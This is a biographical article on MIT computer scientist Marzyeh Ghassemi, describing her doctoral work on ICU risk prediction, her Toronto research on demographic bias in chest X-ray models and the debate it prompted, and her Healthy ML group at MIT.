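# Marzyeh Ghassemi: education, career and the Healthy ML group at MIT

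## What did Marzyeh Ghassemi study, and what did her MIT doctorate produce?

Marzyeh Ghassemi is a computer scientist who works on machine learning for health, which uses computer models that learn patterns from patient data. She is an associate professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where she leads Healthy ML, a research group that aims to make medical models robust, private and fair. Her interest in fairness began with a question from a member of her thesis committee during her doctorate, which she completed at MIT in 2017.

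### Degrees and scholarships

Her Healthy ML biography, *Marzyeh Ghassemi*, lists two bachelor's degrees from New Mexico State University, in computer science and electrical engineering. She was a Goldwater Scholar there, an American award for undergraduates who plan a research career in science or engineering. She had thought about working in health care, but "the pull of computer science and engineering was stronger", she told MIT News in *Improving health, one machine learning system at a time*. Jason Ackelson, the director of New Mexico State's Honors College, helped her apply for a Marshall Scholarship, which pays for Americans to study at British universities. She used it to study at Oxford, where she earned a master's degree in biomedical engineering in 2011 and first became interested in machine learning.

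Her doctoral adviser at MIT was Peter Szolovits, a computer science professor who applies artificial intelligence to medicine. According to Community Jameel's *Marzyeh Ghassemi finds the right guiding star*, she first spoke with him in early 2010, while deciding where to apply, and again that December, when MIT had admitted her and she had to choose a laboratory. She has since said that choosing a mentor matters more than choosing a topic: "It's not the project that makes you successful." *Peter Szolovits' Students*, his record of the theses he has supervised, lists hers under June 2017, with two readers: John Guttag, an MIT computer scientist, and Leo Anthony Celi, of MIT's Laboratory for Computational Physiology.

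### Hospital data, prediction and AUC

During her doctorate, Ghassemi worked with intensive care doctors at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Gent (2018), in *Marzyeh Ghassemi*, reports that she came to see information overload as one of their biggest problems. Patients in an intensive care unit (ICU) can change condition within minutes, and the unit produces far more data than its staff can follow. Bedside monitors take a reading about once a second, though hospitals often store only one every 5 to 60 minutes. Blood tests come back hours apart. The record also includes fluids, drugs, and written notes from nurses, doctors and radiologists.

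Most of her doctoral work used records from that same hospital. They came from MIMIC II (Multiparameter Intelligent Monitoring in Intensive Care), a database of 26,870 adult patients treated in its ICUs between 2001 and 2008, with names and other identifying details removed. The database is public, so outside researchers can test new methods on the same hospital's patients and compare results.

To build a model that predicts death in hospital, researchers start with the records of past patients whose outcomes they know. They turn each record into a list of numbers, or features, such as age and blood pressure. An algorithm then searches for the combination of features that best separates the patients who died from those who lived. Finally, the researchers test the model on patients they kept out of the training data and compare its predictions with what happened.

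The usual measure of such a model is the AUC, or area under the curve. It is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A good AUC does not determine how high a risk score should be before it worries a doctor, or how many false alarms the ward would get.

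ICU data is hard to work with because records are long, patchy and irregular, and no two patients have measurements at the same times. Ghassemi's thesis, *Representation learning in multi-dimensional clinical timeseries for risk and event prediction* (2017), is about having a model find a shorter list of numbers to represent each record, which is what "representation learning" means. She wanted this list to improve predictions of outcomes that matter and not merely duplicate markers of illness that medicine already knows. She tried the idea in four case studies.

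### From clinical notes to a risk of death

Severity scores in intensive care mostly use measurements and leave out staff notes. In *Unfolding Physiological State*, Ghassemi, Naumann and colleagues (2014) used 473,764 notes on 19,308 adult patients from MIMIC II. They excluded discharge summaries because these typically state whether the patient died, which was the outcome they wanted to predict. After removing common words, they kept the 500 most informative words for each patient, which cut the vocabulary from over a million terms to 285,840.

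The researchers then used a topic model, which sorts words into themes without human labels. Their model, Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA), treats each note as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words that tend to appear together. They set the number of topics to 50. One topic included "intubated", "vent", "secretions" and "propofol" (a sedative), and they labeled it respiratory failure. Another included "cabg" (heart bypass surgery), "artery", "coronary" and "valve". The model represented each note as 50 numbers, one per topic, that add up to 1.

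Suppose a nurse writes a note one morning about a patient on a ventilator, and the model assigns 0.6 of it to respiratory failure and the rest to other topics. If an X-ray report from later that morning gets 0.2 for respiratory failure, the patient's average for that topic is 0.4. The researchers averaged all of a patient's notes this way over the first 12 hours of the stay, then the first 24, and so on in 12-hour steps up to 240 hours.

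To the 50 averages they added three facts from admission: age, sex and SAPS II, a standard score of how ill a patient is. They fed all 53 numbers into a linear support vector machine, an algorithm that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. A higher sum means a higher estimated risk, and a cut-off separates likely deaths from likely survivors. They trained separate models for death in hospital (10.9% of patients), within 30 days of discharge (3.7%) and within a year of discharge (13.7%), using 70% of the patients for training and the other 5,784 for testing.

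| Information given to the model | AUC, death in hospital | AUC, death within 30 days of discharge | AUC, death within a year of discharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and SAPS II at admission | 0.771 | 0.683 | 0.692 |
| Topics, first 12 hours of notes | 0.728 | 0.695 | 0.681 |
| Admission facts and topics, first 12 hours | 0.840 | 0.761 | 0.743 |
| Admission facts and topics, first 120 hours | 0.854 | 0.796 | 0.760 |
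| Admission facts and topics, first 240 hours | 0.798 | 0.750 | 0.722 |
| All notes, severity scores and diagnoses from the whole stay | 0.961 | 0.818 | 0.813 |

Twelve hours of notes predicted deaths in hospital less well than the three admission facts, but the two together predicted them much better than either alone. The notes evidently held information that the severity score missed. Predictions got somewhat worse after about 120 hours, probably because so many patients had died or gone home by then and those who remained were harder to tell apart.

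The 0.961 in the last row is the most impressive figure, but it is also the least useful. Collecting every note from a stay requires knowing that the stay is about to end, and hospitals often assign diagnosis codes only after discharge. Ghassemi and colleagues warned that such hindsight models don't help clinical staff. The 0.84 is more useful because it comes from information a hospital would have half a day into the stay.

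At its cut-off, the 12-hour model correctly flagged 64% of the patients who died and correctly cleared 85% of those who lived. In a test group of this size, that means it caught roughly 400 of some 620 deaths and raised about 770 false alarms, so around two in three of the patients it flagged survived. An AUC can say little about how well a model performs at a particular cut-off. The model that used only facts known at admission had a respectable AUC of 0.771 but marked 99% of survivors as likely deaths.

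An earlier system by Caleb Hug, another of Szolovits' students, had scored higher than 0.84. It reached 0.88 to 0.89 with several hundred measurements per patient, though on a different selection of patients. The topic model added a new source of information, in a form that doctors could inspect. The death rates associated with its topics ranged from 3% to 30%. Heart surgery was at the low end, since surgeons often turn down patients who are not fit enough. One of the topics with the highest death rates was full of words such as "family", "care", "status" and "plan", which the researchers interpreted as talk about end-of-life care. If they are right, the model's predictions partly reflected what the staff already believed about a patient's chances, which makes the predictions more accurate but less informative to doctors.

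### Sparse signals, blood-pressure drugs and voices

Averaging a patient's notes discards their order, so a patient who is getting worse can look the same as one who is recovering. The second case study used multi-task Gaussian processes to model change over time. A Gaussian process fits a likely curve to scattered measurements and estimates how uncertain the curve is in the gaps. The multi-task version fits several curves at once and estimates how they vary together, so readings of one signal help estimate missing values in another.

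Ghassemi, Pimentel and colleagues (2015), in *A Multivariate Timeseries Modeling Approach to Severity of Illness Assessment and Forecasting*, tested this on 35 patients with traumatic brain injuries. They cut artificial gaps in clean recordings of blood pressure and of pressure inside the skull, and had the models fill them. For skull pressure, the typical error was 0.69 with the joint model and 0.91 with a model that treated each signal alone. They then fitted the method to changes over time in nine note topics from 10,202 MIMIC II patients, and used the fitted settings, which describe how the topics change and move together, as features. The AUC for death in hospital was 0.702 with SAPS I, an older severity score, and 0.812 with the score, the average topics and the new features combined. The team did not report the score and the topics together without the new features, so it is hard to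 tell how much of the gain came from the Gaussian process. Adding its features to the topics alone raised the AUC from 0.759 to 0.788.

The third case study predicted the use of a treatment, because even an accurate estimate of a patient's risk of death is not enough for a doctor to decide what to do. The treatment was vasopressors, drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure but can also do harm, and that patients may stay on longer than they need to. *Understanding vasopressor intervention and weaning*, by Wu, Ghassemi and colleagues, used a switching-state model, which assumes that a patient is in one of several hidden conditions at any hour and that vital signs follow a different pattern in each. The model infers the conditions from the data, and the probability that a patient is in each one becomes a feature.

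Across 15,695 patients, these features combined with the raw measurements predicted whether a patient would need a vasopressor within two hours with an AUC of 0.92. The AUC was 0.88 for predicting a need at least four hours ahead, which would give staff time to prepare, and 0.71 for predicting whether a patient was ready to come off the drug. The raw measurements alone scored 0.89, 0.83 and 0.67, so adding the hidden conditions improved the predictions modestly.

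The model often predicted that patients were ready to come off the drug well before the staff stopped it, in one case almost ten hours before. Wu and colleagues took this as a sign that many patients had stayed on treatment too long. They may be right, but records of what doctors did cannot show that stopping earlier would have been safe.

The fourth case study was set outside the ICU. The way people speak can damage their vocal folds, but clinicians may not observe the harmful speech habits during a short visit. For *Learning to Detect Vocal Hyperfunction From Ambulatory Neck-Surface Acceleration Features* (2014), Ghassemi, Van Stan and colleagues taped a motion sensor to the necks of 12 women with vocal fold nodules and 12 healthy women of similar age and occupation. Using a week of loudness and pitch recordings, their model classified 22 of the 24 women correctly. The researchers acknowledged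 that, with so few people, this was only a first indication.

A second voice study was harder because nobody could mark when a person was misusing their voice. In *Uncovering Voice Misuse Using Symbolic Mismatch*, Ghassemi, Syed and colleagues (2016) used an algorithm to group more than a hundred million individual vocal fold movements, from 22 people over 253 days, into clusters of similar shape. They then compared how common each cluster was in healthy speakers and in patients with muscle tension dysphonia, a strained or tired voice without visible damage. The patients' mix of movements differed from that of healthy speakers and moved closer to it after voice therapy, according to MIT News' *How machine learning can help with voice disorders*. Guttag, who worked on both voice studies, said this one was the first to use machine learning to provide objective evidence that such therapy works.

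### Celi's question

Each AUC above measures performance across a whole group of test patients. A model can rank patients well overall but do badly for a minority, because a small group has little effect on the AUC. During a meeting about her doctoral work, Celi asked Ghassemi whether she had checked how well her models performed across genders, insurance types and self-reported races.

She had not designed the models with this in mind. "The mindset at the time was to use all available data", she told MIT News in 2024, and to expect a model to pick out the right features itself. When she checked, she found gaps between the groups. The topic models already had each patient's sex among their inputs, but a model can include a patient's group and still predict worse for that group. Such gaps became the subject of much of her later research, and Ghassemi now traces them to biases in health data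 and to standard technical habits. Szolovits credits her with awakening his own interest in bias in medical AI.

### Student service and the Teller Award

Ghassemi also spent much of her time at MIT trying to improve other students' working conditions. As a Graduate Student Council officer, she campaigned for back-up childcare for all graduate students. The council put $30,000 into a pilot, the administration matched it, and MIT now funds the program in full. She also helped win a third month of maternity benefits for women in her department's graduate program and a 4% rise in graduate stipends, and she organized the university's first Hacking Discrimination event. In 2018 she received the Seth J. Teller Award, which MIT founded that year in memory of a professor in her department. According to MIT EECS's *The Seth J. Teller Awards for Excellence, Inclusion, and Diversity*, it honors students,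 staff and faculty who embody those values in their work, research or teaching.

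## What did Ghassemi do at Verily, the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute?

After finishing her doctorate in 2017, Ghassemi worked in California and then in Toronto, where she set up her own laboratory, before returning to MIT as a professor in July 2021. In Toronto, she and her colleagues used some of the largest public collections of chest X-rays to study Celi's question of whether a model works equally well for different groups of patients.

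### Verily

According to her University of Toronto biography, Ghassemi was a visiting researcher at Verily and a postdoc with Szolovits at MIT. Verily is a health technology company that began as Google's life sciences division and became a separate company under Alphabet, Google's parent, in 2015. Toronto's Department of Medicine, however, wrote in September 2018 that she was coming from "a post-doctoral fellowship at Google". The department probably merged the two posts, an easy mistake given Verily's history, and the biography is more specific about both employers. The department does confirm that she was still in California in March 2018, when she traveled to Toronto to speak at a symposium on digital health. Neither account describes her work at Verily, and her MIT biography does not mention the company.

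### A joint post in computer science and medicine

Ghassemi joined the University of Toronto in the fall of 2018 as an assistant professor of computer science and medicine. She was the first person the Department of Medicine had recruited jointly with Computer Science. She also became a faculty member of the Vector Institute, an independent non-profit in Toronto that has carried out and supported AI research since 2017.

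She named her laboratory Machine Learning for Health, or ML4H. There she continued her doctoral work on predicting how long patients would stay in hospital and whether they would need treatments such as transfusions or ventilators. In her joint post she was among doctors who study how to improve hospital care, and the Department of Medicine reported that she had already begun working with some of them. Gent wrote that Ghassemi hoped to test her algorithms in local hospitals.

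MIT Technology Review put Ghassemi on its 2018 list of 35 Innovators Under 35 for turning messy hospital data into useful predictions. Gent, writing for the magazine, pointed out that even highly trained specialists can disagree about a diagnosis or treatment, so a medical model often has no undisputed right answer to learn from. Also in 2018, CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, appointed her to a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. In 2019 she received a federally funded Canada Research Chair in machine learning for health.

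Some of the laboratory's work made hospital data easier to use. MIMIC-Extract, which she and colleagues released with open code, cleans and organizes the records in MIMIC-III, a later version of the intensive care database from her thesis. The laboratory also looked for bias. According to the Vector Institute's *Vector researchers co-lead first ACM Conference on Health, Inference, and Learning* (2020), she and four co-authors tested language models on clinical notes and found many performance gaps by gender, ethnicity and insurance, often in favor of the majority group.

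### CheXclusion

Many places have too few radiologists, which makes software that reads chest X-rays attractive. By 2020 researchers had reported models that matched specialists, but usually gave one score for all patients. Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari, a researcher at Toronto and the Vector Institute, worked with Ghassemi and others to break such scores down by patient group.

Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *CheXclusion*, used three public collections with 707,626 images in total:

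- MIMIC-CXR has 371,858 images of 65,079 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, the Boston hospital that also supplied most of Ghassemi's thesis data.
- CheXpert has 223,648 images of 64,740 patients at Stanford Hospital.
- ChestX-ray8 has 112,120 images of 30,805 patients at the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

All three record sex and age. Only MIMIC-CXR could be linked to race and insurance, and about 100,000 of its images lack that information.

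The team trained a neural network on the images alone, with no other information about the patients. For each image, it estimated the probability of 14 labels, including pneumonia, an enlarged heart and "no finding", meaning no disease. The team used 80% of the data for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing, and kept each patient's images in only one of these sets. They trained each model five times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

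They then compared each group's true positive rate, the share of patients with a disease whom the model correctly flags. A gap of 0.10 means the model catches 10 more of every 100 ill patients in one group than in another. The table gives the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups, averaged over all labels.

| Training and test data | Average AUC | Average gap between the sexes | Average gap between age groups |
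|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.834 | 0.072 | 0.245 |
| CheXpert | 0.805 | 0.062 | 0.270 |
| ChestX-ray8 | 0.840 | 0.190 | 0.413 |
| All three combined | 0.859 | 0.045 | 0.215 |

In MIMIC-CXR, the average gap between racial groups was 0.226, rising to 0.440 for pneumonia, and the average gap between types of insurance was 0.100. Women had a lower rate than men for 10 of 13 diseases. Patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, had a lower rate than the middle-ranking insurance group for 10 of 13, and Hispanic patients fell below the middle rate for 9 of 13. The evidence on sex was weaker in CheXpert, where women did worse on seven diseases and men on six.

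The combined data produced the smallest gaps, and the team suggested that mixing data from different hospitals dilutes the quirks in how each one collects it. That may be right, but the gaps aren't directly comparable, because the combined model covered only the eight labels that all three collections share. Those labels exclude emphysema, for example, which had the widest possible age gap, 1.00, in ChestX-ray8.

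The researchers doubted that collecting more images from the groups that do badly would be enough to close the gaps, because a group's share of the patients with a disease was significantly related to its gap in only 6 of 33 tests. In ChestX-ray8, women made up 45% of the patients with each of three conditions, yet they trailed men by 0.155 on one and led by 0.047 on another. But each test used at most 14 labels and a strict significance threshold, so it could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

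### The underdiagnosis study

A missed disease does the most harm when the model also declares the patient healthy. If a hospital uses the model to decide whom a doctor sees first, a patient with the wrong disease label will still get attention, but one labeled "no finding" may be seen last. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues studied this error in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, which *Nature Medicine* published in December 2021, a few months after Ghassemi had moved to MIT.

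The underdiagnosis rate is the share of patients with a disease whom the model labels healthy. For example, if a hospital X-rayed 100 women and 100 men who all had a lung disease, and the model labeled 30 of the women and 20 of the men "no finding", the rate would be 30% for women and 20% for men.

The team used the same 707,626 images and almost the same models as in *CheXclusion*. In MIMIC-CXR, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women and for patients who were Black, Hispanic, under 20 or on Medicaid than for other groups. The rate was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women, and the highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid.

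Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues charted the rates for each group but did not state them in the text. For a sense of scale, a later study of a different kind of model, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, used the same measure on MIMIC X-rays and found a difference of around 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80.

The results were less uniform in the other two collections. The supplement to *Medical Imaging Algorithms Exacerbate Biases in Underdiagnosis*, an earlier version of the study by Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues, reports that in CheXpert the worst-affected age group was 20 to 40 and women's rate was only slightly higher than men's. In the NIH data, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates. The NIH hospital is unusual in admitting only people with illnesses that its researchers are studying,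 and the test set had just 37 "no finding" images from patients over 80.

The team also measured overdiagnosis, the share of healthy patients whom the model labels ill, to check whether the model simply made more mistakes of every kind for some groups. Groups with more underdiagnosis generally had less overdiagnosis, so the errors leaned toward calling those patients healthy. Doctors already underdiagnose some of these groups, and the training labels come from doctors' reports. The researchers believed the model added further missed cases, which they called bias amplification.

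The comparison between groups depends heavily on the choice of measure. The team also calculated how often patients whom the model had labeled "no finding" were actually ill, and on that measure women did better than men and the young better than the old. Young patients are less often ill, so a "no finding" result is more likely to be right for them, even if the model misses a larger share of those who are ill. When disease is more common in one group than another, no imperfect model can equalize all of these error rates at once. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues gave priority to underdiagnosis because of the harm it does in triage, and they asked regulators to check for it before approving such software.

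### The dispute over dataset bias

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), three researchers at Imperial College London, accepted that the gaps existed but disputed what they meant. In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, they pointed out that the groups differed in age and in how common each disease was. In CheXpert, "no finding" applied to 7% to 9% of women over 40, depending on race, but to 14% to 21% of women under 40. A model can pick up signs of age from an X-ray and learn that younger patients are more often healthy. With a single cut-off for everyone, it will then classify more of the young patients who are ill as healthy. Even if doctors had labeled every image correctly, this would raise underdiagnosis and lower overdiagnosis, which is the pattern the study found.

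Their other main objection was to the test data. The team had split each collection at random, so any mistakes doctors made about a group were in both the training and test labels. Suppose doctors had missed a disease in ten women and recorded them as healthy. A model that reproduced those mistakes would match the labels and look accurate, while a model that detected the disease would appear to have made ten errors. But those errors would count as overdiagnosis, and the study found underdiagnosis in women. Biased labels could therefore hide the true size of the problem, but the differences in age and disease rates better explain the pattern.

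The labels were also noisy. Software had extracted them from radiologists' written reports, and when tested against radiologists' own annotations, it had scored as low as 0.76 out of 1 for "no finding". Bernhardt and colleagues wanted to know the cause because it determines the remedy, but they did not suggest that the models were fair. Engineers can reweight the data or adjust the cut-offs if the groups differ in age or disease rates, but someone has to label the images again if doctors have mislabeled one group more than another.

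In a second letter to the journal, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022), Mukherjee, Shen, Liu and colleagues also called for an analysis that accounts for other differences between the groups. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues answered both letters in a single reply in *Nature Medicine* that year. They had already addressed some of the same points in their original article, where they acknowledged that their labels were "not an unbiased ground truth" and warned that the labeling software might itself be biased. They also argued there that a higher underdiagnosis rate puts a group at a disadvantage even when it results from a difference in how common the disease is.

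They also considered separate cut-offs for each group but saw several problems. Small groups provide too little data to set a cut-off reliably, the number of cut-offs multiplies with each added characteristic, and people do not always report their race consistently. Equalizing underdiagnosis this way could also create large gaps in overdiagnosis.

The study gives hospitals good reason to check a model's errors by patient group before using it, since an ill patient sent home because of an error is worse off whatever caused it. The claim that models amplify doctors' bias is less well supported. Testing it would require labels that do not depend on the original reports, such as new readings by several radiologists or confirmed diagnoses.

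### Workshops, conferences and AHLI

Ghassemi also helped create places for researchers in this field to meet and publish. As a student, she organized a 2014 workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. She later co-organized the conference's Machine Learning for Health (ML4H) workshop from 2016 to 2018. Doctors came to the 2016 workshop to give five-minute pitches about clinical problems that needed data-driven solutions, according to NeurIPS's *Machine Learning for Health*. The organizers hoped the pitches would lead to new collaborations.

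In 2020 she launched the Conference on Health, Inference, and Learning (CHIL) and served as its general chair. The Vector Institute called it her "brainchild". She had planned to hold it in Toronto, but it took place online that July. She said the field needed it as "clinical machine learning moves from off-the-shelf adaptations to domain-relevant innovations", meaning methods designed for medicine from the start. The next year, the ML4H workshop left NeurIPS and became its own symposium.

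Both meetings now belong to the Association for Health Learning and Inference (AHLI), a non-profit that Healthy ML credits Ghassemi with founding. It dates from 2021, according to a tax filing on Siviq, a website with data on American non-profits. The 2024 filing lists her as one of ten unpaid board members. AHLI took in $2.15 million that year, up from about $450,000 the year before. It spent about $241,000 in 2024, partly on research prizes and student travel. CHIL had 221 attendees in New York in June 2024.

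AHLI is still running both events in 2026. The seventh CHIL took place at the Seattle Children's Research Institute on June 29 and 30, as Healey, Fries and colleagues (2026) record in *Conference on Health, Inference, and Learning (CHIL) 2026*. ML4H meets in Sydney on December 6 and 7. ML4H's *Accepted Papers* (2026) lists 81 papers for its published proceedings and 72 for a separate "findings" track.

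## What is Ghassemi's role at MIT, and who works with her?

Ghassemi returned to MIT as an assistant professor in July 2021, four years after completing her doctorate there, and became an associate professor in 2024. Her group had 17 researchers in November 2026. She supervises some of them jointly with colleagues who work on heart disease, language or the brain.

### Two appointments and several laboratories

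As in Toronto, she has a joint post in computing and medicine. The Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science (EECS) reports to both MIT's School of Engineering and its Schwarzman College of Computing. The Institute for Medical Engineering and Science (IMES) houses the Harvard-MIT Program in Health Sciences and Technology (HST), which trains engineers and doctors together. According to MIT AeroAstro's *School of Engineering welcomes new faculty*, she was one of 15 new professors that year. Two of the others, Yoon Kim and Ashia Wilson, now advise students with her.

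MIT professors often do their research in laboratories that draw people from many departments. Ghassemi has ties to four main ones:

- The Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems (LIDS) is where MIT News placed her group in 2024. She is a principal investigator there, meaning that she leads her own research program.
- The Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) hosts some of her students and postdocs.
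- The Institute for Data, Systems, and Society (IDSS) has its own doctoral students, two of whom work in her group.
- The Jameel Clinic is MIT's center for machine learning in health. It funds a fellowship for one of her students and took part in her recent research on pregnancy.

She also works with the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. The lab's profile of her lists a 2024 paper on adapting large models to new tasks, which she wrote with co-authors including Jiacheng Zhu, then a postdoc in her group.

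### Rank, tenure and named chairs

Ghassemi became an "Associate Professor Without Tenure" on July 1, 2024, according to MIT EECS's *Department of EECS Announces 2024 Promotions* (2024). Professors at this rank have fixed-term appointments. Under MIT's *3.1 Search, Appointment, and Promotion Process for Faculty*, a department recommends the promotion if it thinks the person's research and teaching show promise of further progress toward tenure. MIT's president makes the final decision.

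Each appointment lasts at most five years, and the total time before tenure is normally no more than eight years, plus any extensions. If MIT neither reappoints nor promotes a professor, the job ends with the current term. For Ghassemi, eight years from July 2021 would end in mid-2029.

McCormick (2026), in *Could AI be used to predict pregnancy complications?*, still called her an associate professor on December 3, 2026. MIT has both tenured and untenured associate professors, so the title does not show whether she has tenure. She is not among the seven people listed as receiving tenure in MIT EECS's *Department of EECS Announces Promotions* (2025) or the four in MIT EECS's *Department of EECS Announces 2026 Promotions* (2026). She is also not on the School of Engineering's tenure lists, which have 11 names in MIT News' *The tenured engineers of 2025* (2025) and 10 in the following year's.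 She is only five years into a period that normally lasts up to eight, so her absence does not indicate that MIT has denied her tenure.

Ghassemi has held two career development chairs, which are named professorships for faculty early in their careers. She held the Hermann L. F. von Helmholtz chair as an assistant professor and became the Germeshausen Career Development Professor on July 1, 2024 (MIT EECS, *The Department of EECS announces new Career Development chairs*). *The tenured engineers of 2026* (Silva, 2026) lists the von Helmholtz title under Tami Lieberman, an MIT microbiome researcher.

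Ghassemi's Canadian posts have most likely ended, though none of the MIT pages cited here gives an end date. In 2024, MIT EECS described her as a Vector Institute faculty member with a Canada CIFAR AI Chair and a Canada Research Chair. Her department's notice about the Germeshausen chair that year mentioned none of the three, and neither did her Healthy ML biography in June 2026. MIT HST's *Ghassemi, Marzyeh* still listed the CIFAR chair at Vector in January 2026, and an MIT advising page listed all three posts that September. But both pages are probably out of date, because they also listed her von Helmholtz chair about two years after she had moved to the Germeshausen chair.

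### The Healthy ML group

Healthy ML aims to make its medical models robust, private and fair. The group considers health a harder problem than games or object recognition because medicine has no clear score for a model to learn from, as Go does with wins and losses. Two hospitals may treat the same patient differently, and doctors change their practice as evidence comes in. The group also says a model must not learn rules that harm minorities.

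On November 18, 2026, Healthy ML's *Our Lab* listed three postdocs, 13 doctoral students and one master's student. Some of them work directly on one of the group's three aims:

- **Robust:** Kumail Alhamoud designs tests for models under distribution shift, which occurs when the data a model meets in use differ from its training data, for example because it has moved to another hospital.
- **Private:** Vinith Suriyakumar studies differential privacy, a mathematical way to limit how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data.
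- **Fair:** Awa Dieng, who previously worked at Google DeepMind, looks for the sources of bias in models so that developers can choose a suitable remedy.

Others work more directly on medical care. Hyewon Jeong has a medical degree and works on patient records and signals that change over time, much as Ghassemi did in her thesis. Lena Stempfle, a postdoc, studies how to make predictions when some of a patient's measurements are missing. Dylan Mack examines how people in health care make decisions and how machine learning could support them.

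The group also works a lot on language models, which barely featured in Ghassemi's doctoral research. Yuxin Xiao tries to make them safer and better at reasoning for uses such as health care. Chantal Shaib, another postdoc, studies how variations in wording affect the models.

MIT does not let individual professors admit doctoral students, so applicants apply to EECS, IDSS or HST and state that they would like to work with Ghassemi. Undergraduates and master's students first find a doctoral student or postdoc with similar interests, who can then advise them. Prospective postdocs send a résumé and a short research plan, and those who seem a good fit get a 30-minute meeting.

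### Teaching and committees

Ghassemi created the EECS course 6.882, "Ethical Machine Learning in Human Deployments". She also revised HST 953, a course in the Harvard-MIT program, to cover more recent issues in machine learning. When MIT EECS promoted her, it said she had a reputation as "an excellent mentor".

She has helped choose graduate students for IMES and served on the School of Engineering's committee on gender equity among faculty. She also joined MIT's presidential committee on distinguished fellowships. As a doctoral student, she had served on a similar committee, where she helped MIT students apply for international scholarships.

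### Collaborators

Her oldest research ties at MIT are with Szolovits, who supervised her doctorate, and Celi, whose question about patient groups led her to study bias. Celi and Ghassemi now both belong to IMES, where he is a principal research scientist.

Four other MIT professors each supervise a member of the group with her:

| Member of Healthy ML | Co-adviser | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Abinitha Gourabathina, doctoral student | Collin Stultz | Checking generative models for use in settings such as health care |
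| Isha Puri, doctoral student | Yoon Kim | Language models that reason |
| Aaron Serianni, doctoral student | Ashia Wilson | Fairness and bias in machine learning |
| Sydney Bailes, postdoc | Laura Lewis | Predicting how an individual's brain will age |

Some of these arrangements have already produced joint papers. Stultz, Gourabathina and Jeong worked with Ghassemi and others on a paper for NeurIPS 2026 about adapting models to perform reliably in the real world. Kim, Puri and the language researcher Jacob Andreas worked with her on a method for training language models to give several answers instead of one, which they presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

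Haoran Zhang, Walter Gerych and Olawale Salaudeen have left the group but published with Ghassemi in 2026. All three contributed to an ICML paper arguing that benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, do not measure whether a clinical model is ready for use. Zhang and Salaudeen also published a paper with her in the journal *Cell* about common failures of AI in medicine. Gerych worked with her and three of her current students on a security problem in which an attacker hides a flaw in an image model, and the flaw becomes active only after someone trains the model further.

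Outside MIT, Ghassemi works with Yeyi Zhu, a research scientist at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a large health care provider. Ghassemi's team used Kaiser Permanente's data on more than 400,000 pregnancies over ten years to build models that predict seven complications, including preeclampsia and stillbirth. Cassandra Parent, one of Ghassemi's doctoral students, is the first author of the resulting paper. McCormick reports that the team also tested the models on a smaller national dataset, because a model trained on one provider's patients may do worse elsewhere.

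### Where former members work

Seven of the 14 former postdocs whom Healthy ML lists are assistant professors: Gerych at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, Xuhai Orson Xu at Columbia, Kai Wang at Georgia Tech, Tom Hartvigsen at the University of Virginia, Saadia Gabriel at the University of California, Los Angeles, Elizabeth Bondi-Kelly at the University of Michigan and Eman Alnabati at Umm Al-Qura University in Saudi Arabia. Another, Salaudeen, is due to become one at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign after a postdoc at Microsoft Research.

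Among Ghassemi's former doctoral students, Zhang is a postdoc at Stanford, Hammaad Adam is an applied scientist at Amazon, and Aparna Balagopalan is a researcher at Writer, an AI company. The list gives no dates, and some entries for people from the Toronto years, such as Seyyed-Kalantari, may be out of date.

### Honors

Most of Ghassemi's honors in this period are early-career awards that include research funding. She received the first while still in Toronto, and its two-year term overlapped with her move to MIT.

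| Year | Honor | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2022 | CIFAR Azrieli Global Scholar | Mentoring, a research network and $100,000 for early-career researchers |
| 2023 | MIT Prize for Open Data | Recognizes MIT researchers who share useful data |
| 2024 | NSF CAREER Award | US government funding for early-career faculty |
| 2024 | Google Research Scholar Award | Company funding for early-career professors |
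| 2024 | AI2050 Early Career Fellowship | Funding from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization, for work on hard problems in AI |
| 2025 | Sloan Research Fellowship | $75,000 over two years for early-career researchers to use flexibly |

Ghassemi joined CIFAR's Learning in Machines & Brains program as an Azrieli scholar, according to the University of Toronto's *Assistant Professor Marzyeh Ghassemi named a CIFAR Azrieli Global Scholar*. Her 2025 Sloan fellowship was in computer science. She was one of 126 recipients, seven of them MIT faculty, according to the MIT Office of Graduate Education's *MIT faculty, alumni named 2025 Sloan Research Fellows* (2025).

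The open data prize went to a team of 15 for ORCHID, a dataset about organ donation. Ghassemi shared the prize with Adam, Suriyakumar, Wilson, staff from six procurement organizations, and Tom Pollard, who works in the same laboratory as Celi. Organ procurement organizations identify possible donors and arrange for hospitals to recover their organs. MIT Libraries' *2023 MIT Prize for Open Data* (2023) describes ORCHID as the first dataset from multiple centers devoted to this process. Like MIMIC, ORCHID is open to outside researchers, who can use it to study the organizations' decisions and find where the process is inefficient.

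According to her AI2050 profile, her project's overall goal is to make models that are accurate and equitable. She aims to remove biased or misleading information from health data before training a model, instead of correcting the model afterwards. This requires knowing which information is misleading, which can be hard to establish, as the dispute over the labels in her chest X-ray research showed. She is also developing tools to monitor models in use, because they can become less accurate as medical practice changes.

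### The Coalition for Health AI

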